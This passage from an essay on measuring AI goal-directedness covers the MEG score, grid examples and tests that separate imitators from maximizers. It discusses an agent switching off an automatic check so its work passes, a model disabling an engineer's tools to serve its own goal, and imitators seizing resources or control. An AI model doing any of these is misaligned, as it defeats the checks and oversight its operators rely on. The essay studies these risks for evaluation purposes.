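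Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 90 per cent of the time. The best prediction is then a 90 per cent chance of going to the cheese, and the average logarithm of the probability it gives to what the mouse does is 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = −0.47. Predicting even odds gives −1, so the mouse scores 0.53 bits.

| How often it takes the goal's option | Best β | MEG in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Infinite | 1 |
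| 90% | 1.10 | 0.53 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | −1.10 | 0.53 |
| 0% | Minus infinity | 1 |

MacDermott and colleagues work through the 80 per cent case using natural logarithms and get 0.19 nats, which is 0.28 bits.

In the bottom row, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it. The researchers intended this, because consistent failure is as unlikely to be an accident as consistent success. For testers who disagree, they suggest making the score negative whenever the system does worse than chance. Testers should at least report whether the system did better or worse than chance. Even then, the cause may be unclear because, as Levine points out, the same behaviour can fit many combinations of a goal and a picture of the world. The mouse might dislike cheese, or it might want cheese but confuse left and right.

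A predictable system can still score low for a given goal. A mouse that always goes left is perfectly predictable, but it finds the cheese only half the time, so it scores 0 for the goal of finding the cheese. If the proposed goal is to be on the left, the mouse scores 1 bit.

### What the researchers proved

Multiplying the utilities by any number except zero, or adding a constant to them, leaves MEG unchanged, which is useful because utility has no natural unit. MEG is never negative without the correction, and a system that chooses entirely at random scores 0. The maximum for each decision is the logarithm of the number of options, so it is 1 bit for two options and 2 bits for four. A system reaches the maximum if it follows a uniquely best or uniquely worst policy.

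Even a perfect system scores less when several policies are equally good. On the walkers' grid, suppose the goal is to reach (0,0) within ten moves. A walker that succeeds every time from (10,0) scores the full 20 bits, because only one route is short enough. From (6,4) there are 210 such routes, so success is 210 times as likely by chance, and the same perfect record scores 12.3 bits. MEG therefore measures how strong the evidence for a goal is, and the lower score does not mean that the walker pursues its goal less when it starts at (6,4).

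MacDermott and colleagues also proved that a system scores 0 for any outcome it cannot affect. They showed that if a system can affect a later outcome only through certain earlier ones, it scores at least as high for the earlier outcomes as for the later one. For example, an agent directed at the state of the world next week must also appear directed at the state of the world tomorrow. A tester can therefore find evidence of a long-term goal without waiting for the later outcome, but a high score for tomorrow's state doesn't show that it is the agent's ultimate goal.

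### The grid experiments

The researchers tried MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts at the top left and has to reach the top right without stepping onto the cliff that runs along the top row between them. On 30 per cent of moves, wind also pushes it up one square. It gains 10 points in the goal square, loses 10 on the cliff and loses 1 on any other square.

One experiment replaced some of a good policy's moves with random ones. The score for the true goal was 2.4 nats with 10 per cent random moves, 0.2 with 50 per cent and almost zero with 90 per cent. An optimal policy scored 37.8 nats in the other experiment, apparently on the same task, so even a few random moves greatly reduced the score. This is probably because the score relies on a family of policies in which serious mistakes are rare, whereas random moves are as common beside the cliff as anywhere else. Persistence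 is much less sensitive to random moves. A walker on an open grid that makes 10 per cent of its moves at random and the rest towards the goal has a persistence of 0.9.

The other experiment made the task easier by enlarging the goal. An optimal policy for each version received two scores, one for the true goal and one for the best-fitting goal that a small neural network could find.

| Squares in the goal | Score for the true goal (nats) | Score for the goal the search found (nats) |
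|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

As expected, success was weaker evidence when the goal was easier, apart from a small rise at the end. The search found stronger evidence for a narrower goal than for the true one, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares. With a single goal square, the search found weaker evidence than the true goal gave. The search can miss the best-fitting goal, so the evidence it finds is only a lower bound.

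### What MEG adds to persistence and plasticity

Persistence and plasticity both require the tester to name a goal first. With MEG, the tester can instead name the variables that a goal might concern and search for the utility function that best predicts the behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that this could help testers find out whether a content recommender is trying to change its users' preferences when nobody knows in which direction.

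The score still depends heavily on the choice of variables. If they include the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because the trivial goal of following that policy predicts its actions perfectly. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues advise against scoring a language model on the text it produces. If the variables leave out what the system is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low.

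MEG also scores behaviour after disturbances, new starts and blocked routes on one scale, because in each case the goal predicts some moves and not others. The persistence measure needs a redefined distance to handle detours, but MEG doesn't, because a policy that plans around an obstacle predicts the sideways step. MEG therefore counts that step as evidence for the goal.

However, longer tasks allow higher scores. Ten independent two-option choices at 90 per cent accuracy score 5.3 bits in total, while a single perfect choice scores only 1 bit. To compare systems fairly, a tester should give them the same task or divide each score by the maximum possible for its task.

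Comparing behaviour with chance can also make a marble count as goal-directed. If a tester treated each movement of a marble in syrup as a choice of direction, "get to the bottom" would predict its path far better than chance. The comparison with devices works better here, because "roll downhill" predicts the path just as well as the goal does. A tester using MEG could do something similar by replacing chance with the predictions of a simple mechanical rule.

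### Why the disturbed cases must be included

MEG averages over the situations the system encounters, so rare disturbances barely affect it. Suppose a system always picks the option that serves the goal in ordinary cases but chooses at random after a disturbance. If 1 per cent of cases involve a disturbance, it scores 0.95 bits out of a possible 1. If half do, it scores 0.19, and if the tester counts only the disturbed cases, it scores 0. The tester should therefore report the disturbed cases separately.

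To compute MEG, the tester has to find out what other policies would achieve in the same environment, either from a model or by running them, so recordings of the system's own behaviour are not enough. For disturbed cases, the tester also has to know how the disturbance changes the effects of each action. Levine's example is a thermostat wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, it switches on the air conditioner and makes the room colder. In the rewired cases alone, the thermostat always takes the worse option, so without the correction for direction it would get the full score. In an equal mixture of the two wirings, it would score 0.

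Even when we know a system's goal, we still need to test it in new situations. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and correctly predicts the effects of each on its usual patients. Suppose doctors want to use it for patients who take another drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. The paper constructs two models of the world that match everything observed so far but favour different treatments for the new patients. So even if we know that the AI is trying to produce the best outcome, its past behaviour doesn't tell us which treatment it will choose.

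They also prove exactly when past behaviour is enough to rule out a choice under an intervention, assuming that the system does what it believes is best and understands the effects of its actions in the original setting. Ruling out a choice tends to be easier if the condition the intervention imposes was already common. Unusual disturbances are therefore the most worth testing, because past behaviour is least informative about them.

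### Rajcic and Søgaard's objections

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They support this mostly with variations on the mouse example.

If the grid contains no cheese, nothing the mouse does affects the utility, so the family contains only the random policy and every mouse gets a MEG score of 0. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that a mouse wandering at random in this grid would count as pursuing cheese, because every strategy is equally good, but they acknowledge in a footnote that MEG doesn't have this consequence. They also rightly add that a score of 0 doesn't show that the mouse has no interest in cheese, since a mouse that searched every corner of the empty grid would get the same score. Persistence has the same problem when the goal is missing, so testers using either measure have to include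 situations in which the cheese is present.

Their next example replaces the mouse with a stone that can't move. They concede that the proof about outcomes a system cannot affect may already cover this case, and it does. The stone scores 0, and its persistence is undefined because it makes no moves.

They then replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Again all policies achieve the same utility, so MEG is 0. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that this depends on how we set up the model. If the utility also depended on how quickly the mouse fell in, for example, its choices could affect the utility. But falling in quickly is a different goal from falling in, and a tester can score the two goals separately. Persistence is undefined here, as it was for the walker in a corner.

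A more serious problem is determining how specific the goal is. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. MEG cannot distinguish between goals for which the same actions are best in every situation tested, and neither can measures of persistence or plasticity.

New situations can separate some goals that score the same. Suppose a mouse always goes to cheese of any kind. If all the cheese is cheddar, "get cheese" and "get cheddar" both score 1 bit. If half the trials offer brie instead, "get cheese" still scores 1 bit, but "get cheddar" predicts nothing in the brie trials, so it averages 0.5 bits. A tester can never rule out every narrower goal this way, but can rule out the ones that matter for a particular decision.

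Some goals differ only slightly in how well they predict behaviour. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, when two routes were equally short, the model took the one with the useless key 67.3 per cent of the time. If we treat this as a single two-option choice, adding "and pick up the key" to the goal improves the prediction by only about 0.09 bits. Reporting only that the model did or did not want the key would be misleading.

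In Rajcic and Søgaard's final mouse example, two mice can each smell the cheese and watch the other. Each mouse's decision affects the other's, which creates a loop that MEG's causal models do not allow. Methods from game theory can handle such loops, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

MacDermott and colleagues don't answer this objection in their paper. Part of the difficulty comes from the example, in which the mice decide simultaneously but also see each other's decisions. If each mouse responds to the other's previous move, there is no loop. But a competing mouse might walk away from the cheese as a bluff, and the tester has to predict how the other mouse would respond to recognise this. Measuring persistence avoids that prediction but would wrongly count the bluff as a bad move.

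Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a system would settle what its goal is. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two artificial tasks, then trained classifiers to identify a network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence that the weights lacked this information because, as they admit, the classifiers may have been unsuited to finding it.

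### Does it matter that the score depends on the observer?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, agree that the observer's choices, which they call a reference frame, are unavoidable. Before judging whether a system is an agent, the observer has to decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which variables might cause its actions, which goals are meaningful, and what counts as adapting.

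Speed also depends on a reference frame, but it is still worth measuring. A passenger walking along a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, but everyone who uses the same frame gets the same answer. Similarly, anyone who uses the same variables, options and utilities will calculate the same MEG. Physics has a formula for converting speeds between frames, but nobody has one for goals. Abel and colleagues have not yet defined their frames mathematically, so scores from different models may not be comparable.

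*The Veto Variable* (2026) responds to the worry about objectivity by arguing that a formal measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to candidate objectives. Critics can then see and challenge the tester's assumptions, but making the assumptions explicit doesn't show that they are good.

Dennett had already rejected the view that goals exist only in an observer's interpretation. He argues that we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it predicts behaviour is a matter of fact. He imagines Martians who can predict a stockbroker's every finger movement from physics alone. They would still miss that countless other movements could have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. He accepts that two interpretations of the same person may work equally well, and considers that a fact about the person too.

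The practical disagreement is smaller than it seems, because Rajcic and Søgaard accept that these measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings. They would rather study goal-directed behaviour in simulations of many interacting agents, where an observer could look for features such as persistence. But even in a simulation, the observer would still have to decide what the agents were persisting towards.

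An observer's freedom to choose the goal distorts the score most when the observer chooses after seeing the results. Ten random choices between two options can form 1,024 patterns, and an observer who searches through enough goals will find one that fits the pattern perfectly. The observer should therefore choose the goal using some of the situations and calculate the score on others. If the system chose at random, the goal will on average predict only half of the choices in the new situations.

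## Which tests separate imitators from maximizers

The same goal can predict two systems' behaviour equally well even if one pursues it and the other only copies a demonstrator that does. Pushing the system or blocking its route exposes cruder imitators, but a good imitator passes these tests. Sharper tests change what the system's actions lead to, make the outcome worthless, or offer a shortcut that the demonstrator always ignored. The table covers all these tests for the five walkers, a marble in a bowl and a thermostat, and assumes that the maximizer learns of each change. For the marble and the thermostat, a "new square" means a new position or temperature.

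| System | Reaches the goal from a new square | Gets round a block | Maintains itself | Adapts if its actions have new effects | Stops if the goal becomes worthless | Takes an ignored shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walker | By chance | By chance | No | No | No | By chance |
| Replayer | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| State copier | By chance | No | No | No | No | No |
| Rule copier | Yes | If the demonstrator would | No | If the demonstrator would | If the demonstrator would | No |
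| Maximizer | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Only if the goal was a means | Yes |
| Marble | Yes | No | No | No | No | Only if it leads downhill |
| Thermostat | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |

Pushing the system to a new square distinguishes the replayer and the state copier from the maximizer, but not the rule copier, which recovers just as the maximizer does. More unusual pushes won't distinguish it either, because the rule copier does what the demonstrator would do on every square.

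Three of the rule copier's entries depend on the demonstrator, so the tester should run the same tests on the demonstrator if possible. The company could give its engineers the same unfamiliar fault it gives the repair agent. If the engineers give up and the agent finds a way to make the check pass, the agent is doing more than copying them.

### Whether a good imitator must pursue the goal itself

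AI safety researchers disagree about whether something like the rule copier is only an imitator. Shah offers imitation learning, in which a system learns from records of someone's behaviour, as a way to build an agent that is not goal-directed. Critics object that the demonstrator may be goal-directed. Ten recorded moves don't determine what to do at (5,−5), so an imitator that moves correctly there must apparently work out the demonstrator's goal and how to reach it. If the demonstrator performs the same kind of computation, it is hard to see why only the demonstrator should count as pursuing the goal.

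Shah's reply depends on what happens when the demonstrator's goal changes. If he took up a new goal and his AI assistant switched to it too, he would conclude that the assistant had been directed at whatever he wanted rather than at the old goal. He would also expect it to have less reason to preserve itself or gather resources than a system that pursued the old goal for its own sake.

The reply works only if the assistant keeps learning. A network trained on records of someone walking to (0,0) will keep walking there after the demonstrator switches to (7,7), unless training continues on the new records, which is the case Shah had in mind. A tester can therefore change the demonstrator's goal and check whether the system follows, with and without further training.

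A fixed network may still differ from its demonstrator in how it responds to extra ability. A goal-directed person with more time or skill gets closer to the goal, whereas a pure imitator with more computing power gets better at matching the demonstrator, mistakes included. If the demonstrator averages 12 steps from (6,4), two more than necessary, extra computing power should bring an imperfect rule copier's average closer to 12, but an imperfect maximizer's closer to 10.

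Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, distinguishes between optimisation that results from imitation and optimisation that produces it. A model that copies an engineer searching for the best repair will also search for the best repair. Another model might have its own goal and predict what the engineer would do because accurate predictions serve that goal. Both models could make the same repairs, but they might behave differently if they could make the engineer more predictable, for instance by disabling all the engineer's tools except one. The first model would not do that because the engineer would not, but doing so could serve the second model's goal by making its predictions more accurate.

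Christiano thought that when the language models of the early 2020s optimised, they did so mostly by imitating people. He observed that it was easier to get a solution by having them imitate a person solving the problem than by setting up a prediction that required the solution. Developers have since used much more reinforcement learning, which rewards results whether or not they resemble anything a person did, so his observation may not hold for current models.

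A model that imitates people for its own ends could turn against them. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator is unlikely to do so. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be a very bad imitation of a person, which an advanced imitator should not be.

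Cohen and Hutter also answer several arguments for the opposite conclusion. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that predicting people well requires decisions about what to pay attention to, and that the part of the imitator making them would have accurate prediction as its goal and might seize resources to achieve it. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part would only ever have seen its decisions affect a calculation inside the computer. The simplest explanation of its experience is that its decisions affect nothing else, so it would have no reason to try to influence the outside world.

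This is plausible for a model trained only to predict people. It is less convincing if developers also train the model on the results of its actions, because events outside the calculation then shape what it learns. The argument from human history is also incomplete, because a company can run thousands of fast copies of an imitator. No human has ever been in that position, so we can't learn from history what a person would do in it.

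### A shortcut that the demonstrator ignored

The rule copier and the maximizer behave differently when the demonstrator doesn't reach the goal in the best way. Suppose a passage was open every time the demonstrator set out from (10,0). A step east from its entrance at (10,2) leads straight to (0,1). A walker who takes two steps north, one through the passage and one south reaches the goal in four steps instead of ten. The demonstrator knew about the passage but always walked west. The maximizer takes the passage, and the rule copier walks west. The random walker takes the four-step route by chance about once in 256 runs.

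The company's repair agents have a similar shortcut. The engineers could always have made the automatic check pass by switching it off, but they never did. A tester could give an agent faulty software in an isolated copy of the company's system, where the agent is able to switch off the check. An agent that does whatever makes the check pass should switch it off if that is less work than a repair, while one that copies the engineers should repair the software.

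An agent might also ignore a shortcut because it doesn't know about it or can't use it, so the tester should first set a separate task that requires the shortcut. Or the shortcut might not serve the agent's goal. An agent that maximises the software's reliability, for example, has no reason to switch off a check that finds faults. A second shortcut that serves both goals, such as a quicker way to locate the fault, would show whether the agent will depart from the engineers' methods at all.

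Varying how many steps the shortcut saves gives stronger evidence than a single trial. If the tester lengthens the passage one step at a time, the maximizer should keep using it until the route through it takes ten steps, the same as the other route, and should stop using it at eleven. The rule copier should walk west at every length.

The test is harder to interpret for language models, because they have learned from many people, some of whom cut corners. A model that switches off the check may be imitating one of them. The tester could invent a shortcut that does not appear in the training data, but nobody would know whether the people the model learned from would have ignored it.

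### Copying a choice and copying a goal

Psychologists who study how people learn from one another have a similar problem. They distinguish imitation, doing what someone else did, from goal emulation, working out what the other person wanted and finding a way to get it. Levy, Roberts-Gaal and Cushman designed a fishing game in which imitation and goal emulation lead to different choices (*No Evidence for Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Social Learning Strategies*).

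The game has three boats, each of which usually catches one kind of fish and sometimes another. Only one kind is valuable at any time, and a mentor always knows which. Participants know what each boat tends to catch but must infer the valuable fish from the mentor's choices. Only two boats are available on each turn. In the crucial sequence, the mentor first chooses a boat with a 20 per cent chance of catching the valuable fish, because the other available boat has no chance. On the second turn the mentor chooses a boat with an 80 per cent chance over one with none, and the third turn repeats the first. The participant then chooses between the 20 per cent boat and the 80 per cent boat. An imitator picks the 20 per cent boat, which the mentor chose most recently and most often, while someone who has inferred which fish is valuable picks the 80 per cent boat.

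The 226 participants chose the option that fitted emulation 62 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The model that best explained their behaviour over the whole game combined emulation with copying the mentor's last choice. Multiplying the reward by ten made no significant difference. The same person can evidently use both strategies, so testers of AI systems should be prepared to find a mixture too.

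Earlier studies that Levy and colleagues summarise suggest that other primates mainly emulate goals and that only humans copy actions in fine detail. Exact copying is therefore not a sign that a system is simple.

The fishing game would not expose a rule copier. The mentor's rule is to take whichever available boat is most likely to catch the valuable fish, and someone who copied that whole rule would choose the 80 per cent boat. The game detects people who copy particular choices, much as a push to a new square detects the state copier.

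### Changing what actions lead to

A rock that happens to fit a pipe can block the water as well as a valve would. If the pipe were wider, the valve would have been made wider too, but the rock would be the same size. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this difference to define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

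In the main example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and decides whether to go left or right. The ground is icy, so the mouse has a 25 per cent chance of slipping and ending up on the side opposite the one it chose. The cheese has a 90 per cent chance of being on the right and is otherwise on the left. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it tries to go left, its chance is 0.3.

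| Chance of slipping | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 90% | Right |
| 25% | 10% | Left |
| 75% | 90% | Left |
| 75% | 10% | Right |

A mouse that wants the cheese should follow the last column once it has learned about each change. The bottom row is a control, because a mouse that switched sides whenever anything changed would go left there.

The method can also separate means from ends. The mouse takes account of the ice only because the mouse's final position determines whether it gets the cheese. If the tester handed over the cheese wherever the mouse ended up, the slipperiness of the ice should stop affecting the mouse's choice. Kenton and colleagues generalize this test. To find out whether a system pursues an outcome for its own sake, the tester stops the outcome from influencing anything later and checks whether the policy still changes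 in response to changes in how the outcome comes about.

The result depends on whether the tester allows retraining. A thermostat rewired to a cooler does not adapt, so Kenton and colleagues do not count it as an agent. They do count the thermostat together with its designers, who would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. Similarly, most reinforcement-learning policies stay fixed after training, but training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. A tester should report results with and without retraining separately, because the result without retraining describes only the deployed system, while the other also describes whatever trains it. Language-model agents are an intermediate case, since their weights can stay fixed while they learn about a change from the prompt or by trial and error during the task.

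Retraining can introduce goals that the designers meant to exclude. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to stop content recommenders from nudging users towards more extreme views, which make their clicks easier to predict. The recommender would maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of actual clicks. But developers often build such models from records of past users. A change in how people react to recommendations would then change the user model and therefore the recommender's policy, so the recommender would still be adapting to its influence on people.

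On the grid, the tester could reverse the controls so that the command "west" moves a walker east. The maximizer would then send "east". The rule copier would do the same if the demonstrator would, so this test does not separate them. Retraining can help if the tester reverses the system's controls but not the demonstrator's. The demonstrator would still send "west", so a system trained to match the demonstrator's new commands would keep sending "west" and walk away from the goal. A system trained on its own results would learn to send "east".

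If a system does adapt, the way it adapts can reveal its model of cause and effect. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) describes simulations of a doctor who treats patients for diseases that an observer cannot see directly. By curing a disease throughout the population and watching how the doctor's treatments changed, the observer could infer how often the diseases occurred together and whether one caused the other. These inferences identified the causes with high accuracy even when the doctor often made mistakes. A rule copier that had learned the doctor's policy would produce the same evidence, so the method cannot show whether the policy reflects the system's own model of the diseases or the doctor's unless the tester already knows where the policy came from.

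### Making the outcome worthless

Psychologists use the same kind of test on animals. Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson argued in 1990 that we should explain an animal's action by its intentions only if experiments show that the action depends on a belief about what it will cause and a desire for that result. *Hierarchical Action Control* gives a similar, widely used working definition, under which an action is goal-directed if it is sensitive to changes both in what it causes and in the value of that result.

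Experimenters test the first kind of sensitivity by training an animal to press a lever for food, then supplying the same food whether or not it presses. The animal presses less, according to *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*. They test the second by making the food less desirable. *Investigating habits* describes an early experiment in which animals learned to press a lever for food and then received the food with a drug that made them ill. When returned to the lever, animals without extensive training pressed less. They had never become ill after pressing, so they seem to have combined what they knew about the lever with what they had learned about the food.

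The lever produced no food during this last stage because, as *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* explains, food would have allowed new learning. The animals might then have stopped because pressing now brought something unpleasant, without anticipating it. Another control is to devalue one reward and not another. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, researchers let mice fill up for 45 minutes on either the flavour of drink they had earned by pressing or a different flavour. Mice with limited training pressed less after the flavour they had earned, which fullness alone would not explain.

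Psychologists usually call an action a habit if it continues after devaluation, sometimes mistakenly. In some experiments, people who had learned to press keys for food kept pressing after eating their fill of it, even after only one day of training. Some researchers concluded that habits had formed very quickly. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the food, perhaps to eat later. They ran a similar experiment with 107 students, using money instead of food, and devalued one outcome by making it cost the students money. Most students responded as people pursuing a goal would, and those who didn't were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. The researchers also reanalysed data from two of the earlier experiments and again found more habit-like behaviour where the devaluation had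 been less effective.

AI testers have to be at least as careful about what the outcome is worth to the system. The company could tell a repair agent that a program has been retired and that nobody will run it or its checks again. If the agent keeps repairing the program, it may be following a habit, or it may not believe the message. It may also value passing the checks for its own sake, in which case the announcement hasn't made the outcome less valuable to it.

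The maximizer's entry for this test is qualified because an experimenter can make food worthless to a rat by making the rat ill, but no announcement will make a short route to (0,0) worthless to a system that maximizes the steps it saves on the way there. Both the replayer and a determined maximizer will carry on, but the shortcut test can then tell them apart because only the maximizer will change its route. Stopping is also ambiguous, since an agent may stop because the engineers would have stopped or because it takes the announcement as an instruction.

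### When behaviour cannot settle the question

If the demonstrator is a perfect maximizer, no behavioural test can separate it from the rule copier, because the copier does what the demonstrator would do in every situation. The shortcut test fails because a perfect maximizer never ignores a useful shortcut, so the copier never does either. To tell them apart, the tester would have to look inside the systems or retrain the copier on a demonstrator with a different goal.

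If an imitator and a maximizer would act alike in every situation, they are equally useful and dangerous, so for many purposes the difference between them would not matter. But in practice the imitator's demonstrators are usually people, who miss some shortcuts and choose not to take others.

The more common difficulty is that the tester sees only some situations. Bellot and colleagues calculate how much uncertainty this leaves about their medical AI, even though we know it is a maximizer. They consider which of two treatments it would prefer for patients whose blood pressure another drug holds fixed. An outcome is worth 1 if the treatment works and 0 if it does not, so before seeing any behaviour, an observer knows only that the AI's estimate of the first treatment's advantage lies between −1 and 1. The AI's record with its usual patients narrows this range to between −0.4 and 0.8, so the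 AI could still prefer either treatment.

Observing the AI in more environments narrows the range and may rule out one of the treatments. These observations help most when the AI knows exactly what will change. If it knows only that something about its patients will be different, its past behaviour rules out nothing.

The observer also has to know what the AI is maximizing. Suppose it has learned its own measure of health instead of the one its developers recorded. If at least 90 per cent of patients who are healthy by the developers' measure are also healthy by the AI's, the observer can still conclude that the advantage lies between −0.64 and 0.82. Without any known connection between the two measures, the advantage could again be anywhere from −1 to 1. The shortcut test also depends on knowing what the AI is maximizing, because even a perfect maximizer has no reason to take a shortcut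 towards some other quantity.

Behaviour can never settle some questions about what a system believes. Bellot and colleagues prove this for one definition of fairness. Under that definition, a decision is fair to someone if it would have had the same value for them had they belonged to a different group. Whether an AI believes its decisions are fair therefore depends on what it believes would have happened to that person in the other group, and any record of its behaviour is compatible with a belief that its decisions are fair.

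### Offering more than enough

Separating maximizers from homeostats requires a different test. The tester lets the system reach its target, then makes more of the quantity freely available and checks whether the system takes the extra, as a maximizer would but a homeostat would not.

The right test depends on which quantity the system maximises. A system that maximises the number of hours a room spends at 20 degrees gains nothing from extra heat, but it may stockpile extra fuel. The tester should therefore also increase the supply of means, such as fuel. Some homeostats store supplies against a shortage too, so the tester should run a version in which future supplies are guaranteed. A system that stops may still be a maximizer if its quantity has a limit, like the maximizer on the grid, which has nothing left to do once it reaches (0,0).

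Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, ran experiments close to this on two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. In the simplest, the model had to keep a quantity near a target while random changes pushed it up and down. At each of 100 steps, the model chose how much to add. Each unit it added earned one point, but whenever the quantity was more than ten units from the target, the model lost ten points for every unit of the gap. Both models mostly succeeded, and when the quantity was too high, they waited for it to fall.

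When managing two independent quantities, both models sometimes pushed one far beyond its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini managed both quantities well for about 40 steps, then kept adding to the second until it was more than 200 units above its target of 100. In another, it kept the first quantity close to its target throughout but added 15 units to the second, then 20, 25, 30 and so on, with a few interruptions, and finished almost 11,000 units above the target.

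Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to a runaway maximizer, but it is hard to say what the model would have been maximizing. Its choices lowered its total points, because once the quantity was well over its target, each extra unit earned one point and then lost ten at every step. If it had been maximizing only the points for adding units, it could have chosen an enormous number immediately, since this task had no upper limit. Adding five more each time looks more like continuing a pattern.

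The same model took too little in another task, where it harvested a resource that grew back. Towards the end of one run, the stock was at its maximum of 20 units, and the model kept harvesting two, three and four units in turn. A maximizer would have taken five every time, which would not have reduced the stock under the task's formula.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the model may be imitating its own past actions, which Arike and colleagues also suspected of their trading agents. They also suggest that the model may fall back on maximising when uncertain, or that its training may have taught it to trade one objective off against another too readily. A tester could separate the first explanation from the others by deleting the history of past actions once the quantity starts to grow unchecked. The models didn't need the history to do the task, so a model that had only been repeating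 itself should recover. Both models are several generations old, and no study appears to have run these tests on newer ones.

### Whose goal it is

The organisational account does not help separate imitators from maximizers, because it sorts systems by whose goal they pursue, not how hard they pursue it. No system in the table maintains itself, so on this account the maximizer's goal belongs to whoever built it, as does the replayer's list. A bacterium does maintain itself, so it has a goal of its own, even though its persistence is close to zero.

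The account does help with Shah's example of an assistant that follows its user's changing goals. The assistant's goal comes from its user, but so does the goal of a maximizer that someone programmed to reach (0,0), which will keep going there whatever its user wants later. Both goals are borrowed, but only the assistant will drop its goal when the user does. A company that wants to be able to change its repair agent's goal therefore has to test for that directly, by changing the instructions halfway through a task, as Menon and colleagues did.
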